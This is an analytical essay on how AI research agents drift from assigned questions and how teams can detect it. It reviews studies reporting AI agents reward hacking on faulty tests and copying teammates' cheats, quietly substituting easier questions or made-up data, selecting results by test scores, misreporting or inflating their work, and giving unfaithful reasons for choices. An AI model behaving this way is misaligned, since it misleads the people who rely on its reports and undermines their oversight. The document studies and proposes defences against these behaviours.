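Even Laudan's flexible model seems to keep one standard fixed. In *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?* (1986), Andrew Lugg points out that a defender of the traditional view could treat Laudan's demand for achievable goals as a "metagoal" for judging other goals. None of this protects a team that insists on a bad goal after an agent has warned it, because an independent check can show that the work no longer matches the assignment but can't show that the assignment was wise.

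### Hard cases

Whether a revision counts as drift depends on who is responsible for the agent and what they asked for. The revisions that led Eurisko to exploit loopholes in the fleet game were not drift, because Lenat wanted to win and regularly reviewed the program's work. The organisers may have wanted more conventional fleets, but they had not set Eurisko's goal. If Lenat had asked for designs that would teach him about realistic naval tactics, exploiting the same loopholes could have taken the work away from its goal.

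**An agent comes to prefer easy experiments.** In the sycophancy example, experiment A is meant to find the cause of the behaviour, and experiment B measures how often it happens. Suppose three of the agent's four attempts at A have crashed, and it expects that rate to continue. A would give 0.9 units of information about the cause if it finished, but with a 0.25 chance of finishing, its expected information is only about 0.23. B's is 0.3, so running B next is reasonable.

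The agent could have reached that decision without new weights, though. If it had lowered its information rating for A to 0.23 and kept the original weights, A would have scored 0.28 and B 0.48. Once an engineer fixes the crashes, A beats B again under the original weights. The revised weights favour ease, so B still leads and the agent keeps choosing the less informative experiment after the reason for doing so has gone. If a fix was likely and the team did not knowingly accept the new weights, the revision was drift, although the first choice it led to was sound.

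Suppose the agent finds that "giving in" covers two behaviours with different causes. Sometimes the model agrees with the user out of politeness but keeps reasoning from the correct fact, and sometimes it adopts the false belief. The agent then rejects the team's question because it concludes that the question has no single answer. This could be the project's most valuable result.

Armando Cíntora's *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* lists three grounds on which Laudan thought scientists could reasonably reject a goal: logic or the laws of nature make it impossible, its supporters cannot define it clearly, or nobody could tell whether they had reached it. Cíntora objects that Laudan fails to separate very difficult goals from impossible ones. Lugg likewise doubts that the lack of a known method is enough to show that a goal is unachievable. An agent that has failed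 for weeks could easily mistake a difficult goal for an impossible one, so its judgment that a goal is impossible should go to the team as a finding to examine.

If the agent reports the problem and the team agrees to split the question, there is no drift. If the agent quietly picks the easier half, the formal definition doesn't count this as drift, because V is zero under every criterion when a question has no possible answer, so no revision can lower it. Most people would still want to call the silent switch drift. They can do so by comparing the work with the team's wider purpose, such as making the model less sycophantic, but the team may never have stated that purpose.

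**The agent that turns out to be right.** Copernicus's astronomy shows how long a good direction can look bad. Kuhn notes that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. It also conflicted with the accepted physics, which required a stationary Earth. It was simpler in that it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the rough pattern of the motions, but calculating positions took no less work. McMullin thinks the early case for it was better than this suggests, because it explained facts that Ptolemy had to assume, such as that Venus and Mercury always appear near the Sun.

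Suppose an agent assigned to improve predictions of planetary positions had switched to Copernicus's system in 1550. Its predictions would have been no better for decades. Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, and a team can fund work on a promising idea without yet believing it. If the team had knowingly agreed to pursue Copernicus's system on that basis, the switch would not have been drift, whatever the result. If the agent had switched without telling anyone, whether it had drifted would depend on how promising the system looked in 1550, and informed astronomers disagreed about that. Kepler's later success would not settle the question, because V depends on what people could have known at the time. Famous successes also make unfashionable directions look safer than they are, because most of the failures are forgotten.

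The definition does not clearly separate drift from a justified change when the goal leaves important priorities open. Cíntora imagines two sixteenth-century astronomers who hold the same values but rank them differently. One cares more about simplicity and chooses Copernicus, while the other cares more about agreement with accepted physics and chooses the Earth-centred system. He argues that no one can decide between their rankings by reason alone. Similarly, if a team asks for research that is both informative and novel, an agent that shifts weight from one to the other has not clearly moved towards the goal or away from it. The same problem arises if the people responsible disagree about what they want. A reviewer can establish that the weights changed without approval, but only the team can decide which priority should come first.

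## Testing whether research agents stay on the question they were given

Drift is defined by comparing what a project would achieve under its old criterion with what it would achieve under the new one. Nobody can compute this difference, but several kinds of test can estimate part of it.

| Test | What the tester compares | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery of withheld findings | The agent's report and a human paper on the same question that the agent has not seen | Work that never reached the main results | Important results that the human authors did not find |
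| Blinded expert rating | Proposals from different sources or stages, with their origin hidden | Choices that have become trivial or irrelevant | Mistakes that the experts would make too |
| Frozen-criterion run | Two runs from the same starting point, one of which may not revise its criterion | Whether the revision helped or hurt | Errors common to both criteria |
| Goal adherence under distraction | The agent's choices with and without a competing goal in view | Sensitivity to outside pressure | Drift that needs no outside pressure |
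| Diversity of methods | How a group's methods are spread at different times | Narrowing of the search | Whether the narrowing was justified |

The frozen-criterion run is the test closest to the definition. Suppose the sycophancy agent changes the weights in its exploration criterion on day eight. The team copies the project's history and remaining budget into two new runs, one with the old weights and one with the new. When both runs end, judges who don't know which weights each run used assess how much each has explained about the cause of the sycophancy, and they need to use a standard that is independent of both criteria.

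One pair of runs proves little, since even identical runs can end far apart, as they did in the puzzle search. If scores from identical runs typically vary by s points, and the team makes n runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s × √(2/n).

If the standard deviation between runs, s, is 2 points on a ten-point scale, four runs of each kind give a standard error of 1.4 for the difference in mean scores, so a real loss of two points could easily be mistaken for chance. Sixteen runs of each kind reduce the standard error to 0.7, but few teams can repeat a long project 32 times. They can instead apply both sets of weights to the same lists of proposed experiments and count how often the top choice differs. This measures how much the criterion has changed, but not whether the change did harm.

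### Measuring diversity with entropy

A group of agents can lose its variety even when every member has a good reason for its own choice. To measure this, a reviewer first sorts the agents' current work into method families, each a set of experiments with the same basic approach. If p_i is the share of agents working in family i, the Shannon entropy of the group is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

measured in bits. It is zero when every agent uses the same approach, and highest when the agents are spread evenly.

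If nine agents study sycophancy and each works in a different family, every family has a share of 1/9 and contributes (1/9) × log₂ 9, or 0.352 bits, for a total entropy of 3.17 bits. If seven agents then switch to counting how often the model gives in under different wordings, while one still retrains the model on different data and one still examines its internal activity, the large family contributes (7/9) × log₂(9/7), or 0.282 bits, and the two small ones contribute 0.352 each. The total falls to 0.99 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally popular families, which drops from nine to about two.

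The result depends on how the reviewer groups the experiments into families. A reviewer who treats each choice of wordings as a separate method would again count nine families and report 3.17 bits. The reviewer should therefore fix the categories in advance, and ideally sort the experiments without knowing their dates. The maximum also depends on the number of agents (five can't exceed 2.32 bits), so comparisons over time need to keep that number the same.

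Low entropy is not always a bad sign, since seven agents may have moved to one method because it works. High entropy can also mislead, because nine agents can score 3.17 bits while none of them works on the question. A sharp fall is best treated as a reason to read the agents' recent proposals. Anthropic has seen ideas narrow among its own research agents.

### Station: commitment and scheduled review

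*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used rediscovery to test Station, a simulated research community. Its six agents run on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They choose their own questions, run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers in a shared archive. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent reads one message from the environment and responds once. The agents have no web access or human help.

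Du and Chung wanted to counter the streetlight effect, the tendency to choose questions because they are easy to investigate rather than because they matter. One of the two mechanisms they added turns an agent into a Supervisor, which stops doing its own research. After a settling-in period, every other agent must send the Supervisor a proposal that names a research direction, explains why a serious human researcher would care about it, and promises to stay with it for at least 60 ticks. An agent that wants to change direction sooner must ask permission. Du and Chung instruct the Supervisor to refuse almost every request, even after bugs or negative results, unless the work has become impossible, for example because an essential software package is missing. The Supervisor may not suggest directions. After the 60 ticks, the agent can renew its commitment or propose something new.

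The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks to reassess its work. GPT-5.5 temporarily replaces the agent's own model and reviews the agent's record in the role of an outside human expert. The system picks the review's topic at random from eleven. One is whether the agent changes direction too quickly or too slowly, and another is whether it has been publishing trivial papers to look productive. Many of the prompts then tell the agent to write the advice into its standing instructions.

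The Supervisor restricts criterion revision, while Meta Reflection schedules it and has a separate reviewer propose it. In one run, an agent had developed a method for analysing how a game-playing neural network keeps track of walls and corridors, which had little to do with the assigned question of how the network plans. After a reflection, the agent moved closer to that question by applying the same analysis to the boxes the network has to push and studying how their positions affect its plans.

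### What Station rediscovered

The three test questions came from papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had chosen for talks. The first is whether a network trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. The second is whether a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure (mathematically, a low rank) that would help predict them. The third is how recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, represent and forget the past. Before any runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 parts. They counted a part as recovered only if the final report stated it and supported it with evidence.

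GPT-5.5 graded the reports. To check the grading, one of the planning paper's authors judged six of them without knowing which system had written each, and agreed with the majority of the automated grades on 64 of 66 points.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one OpenAI agent delegates work to others, and to AI Scientist-v2, which explores experiments by tree search. Both received at least as much experiment time as Station used on average. The table gives the percentage of findings recovered, averaged over three runs. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three language models.

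| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing network | 75.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 to 19.2 |
| Structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4 | 33.3 | 32.4 to 37.0 |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9 | 6.7 | 0.0 to 11.1 |
| Average | 62.7 | 15.4 | 14.4 to 20.6 |

Judging by the records, the other systems seem to have done worse on the planning question because they chose unsuitable things to look for inside the network early on, which held back all the work that depended on those choices. On the language-model question, they seem to have done worse because they kept describing the structure without investigating its uses. Station's agents more often pursued the questions raised by their first findings, but even they recovered only 18.5 percent of the findings about uses.

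Some of Station's success could come from memory. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, and the models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026, so some models may have seen it. But the models failed to produce most of the findings when simply asked, and a remembered result still needed experimental support to count.

### How much the two mechanisms explain

When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent. The biggest loss was in findings that required agents to use an earlier discovery to change the network's behaviour. Without these two mechanisms, agents tended to keep cataloguing what the network represents.

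A fall of 18 points is substantial, but the reduced system still recovered about three times as much as the best of the other systems. Most of Station's lead on this question must therefore come from something else, such as its mixture of models or its shared archive. Du and Chung do not attribute the lead to any one feature.

The comparison removed both mechanisms together, so it can't show which one helped. The Supervisor may have produced the entire benefit, or one mechanism may have done harm that the other outweighed. Testing two more versions, each with only one of the mechanisms, would separate their effects. The comparison also covers only one question, the one on which the full system did best, with three runs of each version.

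Evidence about the agents' behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. The average project lasted 67.0 ticks in the full system and 55.5 in the reduced one, but this difference is expected because the full system has a rule requiring at least 60. Of 92 reflections, 71.7 percent led within ten ticks to experiments that deepened or checked the existing direction. But the Supervisor was already holding agents to their directions, and there is no figure for how often they ran such experiments without a reflection.

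The timing of recovery further complicates the case for persistence. Du and Chung also graded the runs at tick 100, when average recovery was already 61.2 percent, and the remaining 200 ticks added 1.5 percentage points. Agents work alone for their first 20 ticks, so by tick 100 each had time for at most one full commitment.

On the memory question, recovery fell for the group of findings that explain how nonlinear networks suddenly discard old information. It dropped from 25.9 percent at tick 100 to 7.4 percent at tick 300, while recovery of the other two groups rose by about nine or ten points each. Agents on this question often worked on improving the networks' memory under limited capacity, which offers a clear score, and gave less attention to explaining how memory works. The decline would fit a shift towards work that is easier to score. It may also be chance, since the three runs ranged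 from 0 to 59 percent at tick 100, or the final report may have left out earlier findings to make room for later ones.

### One expert and three human papers

Measuring rediscovery misses good ideas that the human authors didn't have. To look for such ideas, Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate the 24 agent proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author rated 75 percent of them 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

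These ratings suggest that the agents spent much of their effort on unimportant questions, even with both mechanisms in place. But the figure leaves out proposals that matched the paper, so it understates the overall quality of the agents' choices. It also reflects one person's taste, and Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about proposals. A scientist may also undervalue approaches unlike their own. Chung co-wrote the planning paper, so the rater came from a group connected to Station, although such a connection would not be expected to lead to low ratings.

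A stronger version of the test would ask several raters to score proposals by human researchers alongside the agent's proposals from the first and last weeks of a project, without telling them where each proposal came from. Low scores for only the agent's late proposals would point to drift, while low scores for its early proposals as well would mean that its criterion was poor from the start.

Agreement with human papers can also mislead. In another Station run, agents studied subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated data. They found that the trait transfers best when the component used to train the second model has a medium capacity, and less well when it is smaller or larger. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern. Lawrence Feng later found that the pattern disappears with enough data and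 a learning rate suited to each size. A rediscovery test based on the human paper would have marked the agents' finding as correct. The agents also found a way to restore the transfer where it had failed. Du and Chung believe this method is new, but the test would have ignored it.

### Giving up the ambitious idea first

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles the data it was set up for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs.

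The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but they went wrong in deciding which ideas to keep.

Pilot runs had shown agents settling on an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some positive results, and never tried the other two methods in its plan. The detector agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small tests with artificial changes to the data. Both agents had started with their most ambitious idea, so by rejecting ideas on weak evidence they ended up with the least interesting one. David Africa, who reviewed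 the personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

The detector agent then argued that no detector of this kind could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. It had treated a difficult goal as an impossible one, an inference that the paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". This fits the definition of drift because the agent replaced the assigned question with an easier claim that nobody had accepted as a substitute. However, the set-up may have encouraged the switch, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to stop and report failure.

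A check for dishonesty would not have revealed the problem. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to strengthen their conclusions. The agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them, and supplied code to reproduce their results.

The agents also had warnings from AI reviewers. In about fifteen rounds, their own review tool never recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the human experts' objections, mixed with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. A test can therefore detect that work has gone off course without correcting it.

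The agents also acknowledged explicit rules about exploration time and paper length early on, but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to information lost when the system condensed its history. A software bug may have made this worse by forcing 14 resets in one run and five in the other, although the papers from both runs failed in much the same way. Such lapses are easy to detect by comparing an agent's instructions and written plan with its log. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) likewise uses agents' records to measure how they conduct research.

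The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned difficult ideas within hours, then stuck with weak ones for days. Kirgis and colleagues complain that the agents did not change course enough, but this only appears to conflict with Station's results, where the remedy was to stop agents from pivoting. A minimum commitment might have helped at the beginning, when the agents were discarding good ideas, but later it would have kept them on a direction they should have dropped.

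This evidence comes from two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core researchers are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. To check whether the model or the software caused the poor results, the researchers repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent improved on the first attempt by finding a dataset with real changes, but it again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It also spent its whole model-use budget in just over two days.

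### Newer models on real research work

More recent models show some of the same habits. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

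The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their work, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the tested models' abilities. An agent that makes this mistake could redirect a whole project towards explaining its own faulty set-up.

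In the next round, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A team should therefore not ask the agent that revised a criterion to judge whether the resulting work is better.

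Epoch's tasks show that the weak judgement in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments is still present in newer models, but they are not designed to measure drift. The tasks are shorter than a research project, and a model can fail them through poor writing or cluttered charts.

### Distraction and competing goals

An agent may also leave its question because something in its environment suggests another one. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measure how far an agent departs from a neutral baseline when its environment contains a competing goal, and when it has had to pursue a different goal for a while as a means to its main one.

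The baseline matters because an agent may sometimes choose the competing activity for good reasons. Suppose the sycophancy agent picks a wording count in 2 of 20 decisions when nothing encourages it to, and in 9 of 20 after testers add a leaderboard ranking agents by the number of wordings they have tried. A simple drift score would be the difference between the two rates, 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. Testers could also have the agent spend a week building faster testing software, which the project needs, and then check whether it returns to the original question.

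All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested drifted further from their goals when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when the environment put adversarial pressure on them, though some drifted much less than others. This seems to happen partly because agents become more prone to pattern-matching as their context, the text they are working from, grows longer. If so, a research agent that has run twenty easy experiments might run another because it continues the pattern. A team could check for this by giving a fresh copy of the agent a short summary of the findings and seeing whether it makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the long history probably influenced the original agent more than the evidence did.

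*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on the same code and examines how pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. This matters for research agents because they often take over a project from an earlier session or another agent.

Tests of this kind rely on a competing goal planted by the experimenters. In the detector run, a series of failed experiments was enough to make the agent settle for a different question, without any planted goal. An agent could ignore every planted distraction and still drift in that way.

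### How cheating spreads between agents

All of these tests can mislead if they examine an agent alone and it later works in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which broke its instructions.

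When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

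Examples had an even stronger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Agents seem to take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed, and any cheat they see shows them how to do it.

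Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12 percent. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always persist.

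Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments concern reward hacking on short tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Nobody has shown that a preference for easy research questions spreads in the same way, but it could, because research agents also read one another's accepted work, as they do in Station's archive. The danger is greatest for a team that relies on several agents to check one another. If the checkers share a record with the agent they are checking, they may pick up its faults, and their agreement is then weaker evidence. A frozen-criterion run should likewise not have access to the record of the run it will be compared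 with.

Vaid's results also suggest that what an agent carries from one task to the next affects how often it cheats. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on the next problem, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32 percent cheated. Among new agents that received only written notes from an agent that had seen the cheat, 39 percent did.

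## Recording why a criterion changed

A frozen-criterion run is possible only if someone saved the old criterion. Kirgis and colleagues could tell that the personas agent had dropped a 42-hour plan after five hours because both the plan and the log survived. When an agent's preferences change without a written record, a later reader can see only that the sequence of experiments changed.

### What an entry should contain

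An ordinary agent log lists prompts, replies and commands in chronological order. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a log organised around versions instead. Every draft, dataset, plan, claim, prompt, policy and evaluator gets an identifier. When an agent edits one of these, the log adds a new version and records its parent, the time and the source of the change. The log also records which version of the evaluator gave each score, so a later evaluator can give a different score without overwriting the earlier one. Rejected candidates and human instructions stay in the log. Eurisko already kept part of this history by recording which rule had created each new rule.

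To judge a change to a criterion, a reader needs to know the old and new versions, who or what proposed the change, the evidence for it, the rejected alternatives, and how each version ranks past candidates. A program can compute the rankings if the candidates and both versions are saved.

Here is an entry for the sycophancy agent. Suppose its list also includes experiment C, which examines the model's internal activity while it gives in, and experiment D, which repeats the count of wordings in a more polite tone.

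| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old criterion | Information 0.6, novelty 0.2, ease 0.2 |
| New criterion | Information 0.2, novelty 0.2, ease 0.6 |
| Proposed by | The agent, on day eight, without human approval |
| Evidence | Three of four training runs for A crashed for lack of memory |
| Alternatives rejected | Lower A's information rating; ask an engineer to fix the crashes |
| Reason given | Easy experiments make better use of the remaining budget |
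| Old ranking | A 0.68, C 0.62, B 0.48, D 0.38 |
| New ranking | B 0.72, D 0.70, C 0.46, A 0.40 |
| Forecast | Within five days, B will find a wording that halves the rate of giving in |

The evidence concerns only A, but the new weights move all four experiments. If the agent had only lowered A's information rating to allow for the crashes, C, which also looks for the cause of the sycophancy, would have led with 0.62. The crashes were therefore a reason to leave A but not to stop looking for the cause. A reviewer can work this out from the entry without trusting the agent's explanation. The new weights also reversed the order of five of the six pairs of experiments, which gives a rank correlation of −0.67 between the old and new rankings.

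The entry doesn't show whether an engineer could have fixed the crashes quickly, so the reviewer would have to ask. A complete record also doesn't make the criterion a good one. Yin and colleagues point out that a log can accurately preserve a bad standard of novelty or a biased benchmark.

### Preregistration when reruns are cheap

The forecast in the entry is a small preregistration. A full one is public and also fixes the methods and analysis in advance. Clinical trials have long had to be registered. Psychology and neighbouring fields adopted preregistration after large projects repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same results. In the best-known project, from 2015, 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, reviews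 this history and notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

One target of the reform was hypothesising after the results are known, which the psychologist Norbert Kerr named in *HARKing* (1998). A plain-language summary of *The Costs of HARKing* compares it to firing at a barn wall and then painting targets around the holes. Kerr's surveys suggested that some forms of the practice were common even though many researchers disapproved of them.

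Researchers disagree about how much harm HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) does. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) reviewed twelve harms that Kerr had proposed and argued that each was misconceived, wrongly blamed on HARKing, lacking in evidence, or stated without accounting for the protection that peer review and public data provide. Searching data for a hypothesis can also be sound. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of searching a DNA database for a match with a known criminal's sample, which is reliable because it would rarely produce a false match. When an agent changes its criterion after a surprising result, readers need to know that the result came before the change.

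When analyses are quick to run, the order of events is much harder to trust. If there is no real effect, a researcher who runs three independent tests at the 5 percent level has a 14 percent chance of at least one false positive, while an agent that runs 100 has a 99 percent chance. Vaccaro tried 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, varying the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

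An agent could run all of these versions in an afternoon and then preregister the one with the best result. Vaccaro's preregistration template therefore has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and proposes preregistering for a model that has not been released yet, because anyone can secretly test an analysis on a model that is already available. A team that controls its agent's computing environment can instead log every run, including those made before preregistration.

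Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* what can be learned from such a log. They gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Half the agents had prompts stating a belief that it does, and half had prompts stating the opposite belief. All were told to be rigorous. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

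In the first round, the two groups of agents got almost the same results. The gap widened as each group used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when the agents chose what to report. One pair of agents found nearly identical negative estimates early on. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt took this as a consistent finding, while the other attributed the estimates to differences between countries and looked for a model that would remove those differences. By the end, the gap between the groups was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The same pattern appeared with three other questions, on coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

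Given only a summary of the final analysis, an AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. Most of the analyses were defensible individually. The bias came from which analyses the agents tried and which one they picked, choices that are recorded only in the log.

Miao and colleagues also use the logs to measure how unusual a reported result is. If t is the reported result, its m-value is

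m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t),

where the shares come from a large set of logged analyses that passed review. For the immigration question they had 4,392. One human team had reported a very strong negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, so only about 66 of the logged analyses were as far out on that side. Of all the human results, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent one would expect if the teams had picked analyses at random. The measure depends on the agents and prompts that produced the set, although a second set from a different model gave similar values.

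Other experiments differ on how easily a stated belief sways an agent. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses and found that telling an agent its hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, while telling it to look for support made a large one. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a similar instruction hardly changed two agents' estimates but reversed the verdict one of them drew from its estimates. A plan that fixed the analysis but not what would count as support would not have prevented this reversal.

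### What auditors find when they see the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much logs help with faults of this kind. They looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers. The systems had to train a program to discover a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that the language models could not have seen it in training.

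*Choosing convenient benchmarks.* Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, listed in a new random order each time. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 percent of its selections. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers showed it the best previous scores, and then 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest level.

Neither system trained on test data. Both sometimes replaced the dataset with a small sample or with data they had made up, and the substitution did not always appear in the finished papers.

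The researchers found no sign that Agent Laboratory deliberately reported only the flattering metric, but the order of the instructions affected which metrics it reported. It reported only one of two equally valid metrics in all 20 runs where the instructions listed that metric first.

Luo and colleagues tested whether research agents pick results by their test scores. They took five finished experiments from the same project and swapped their test scores, so that the best experiment by training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores when selecting, as it should, would have kept its choice. Before the swap, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best experiment 82 percent of the time and never picked the worst. After the swap, it picked the best 31.5 percent of the time and the worst 49 percent. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less.

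For the audit, the researchers collected 200 projects per fault, half with the fault and half without. They planted faults by hand where the systems had produced too few. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Measure, averaged over the four faults | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
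| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code improved its accuracy by a large margin, most of all for detecting training on test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80 percent. The comparison added both at once, so it doesn't measure how much each contributed.

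An auditor with these error rates would still be hard to use. If one project in ten were faulty, a batch of 1,000 would contain 100 faulty projects. The auditor would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

Newer auditors do better. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to search a log piece by piece for breaches of research integrity and another to check each suspicion. On 60 runs that experts had annotated, it found 83 percent of the breaches, and 87 percent of its findings were correct. It then found at least one breach in 299 of 300 further runs by agents built on recent models. The researchers had deliberately left test files within reach and time limits unenforced, which gave the agents more chances to misbehave. But 58 percent of the findings involved misreporting the work or inflating its contribution,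 so the final report is often the least reliable account of what an agent did.

The layout of the record also affects how well an auditor can find errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves each query, its result and the state of the code together. They took 50 claims from one of its projects, falsified 25, and asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of accusations that were right, was 0.965 out of 1 with the record and 0.268 without it. The same model did worse on the records of two other systems. In one of those, all three auditors that checked a certain claim missed that the report had dropped a warning about reusing data. The warning was still in the logs, but scattered across separate experiments.

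Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who could question an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and code. The groups were tiny, and the researchers were testing their own system. The planted errors also suited this method because each contradicted something in the record. An agent that had drifted to easier questions and reported them accurately would leave no contradiction to find. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that problem by also recording revisions to a method's design, but its audit again measures whether claims match the sources, code and experiments behind them.

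### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The entry for the sycophancy agent includes a reason for the change. Even if the agent wrote that reason sincerely, in whatever sense a language model can be sincere, it may have changed its weights because of something else.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and, in its written reasoning, credited the show's fame. The model picked the show in 30 of 30 trials when it was at the top of the list, but in 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom. The choice depended mostly on position, as it did when Agent Laboratory chose its datasets, but the model didn't mention position in its explanation.

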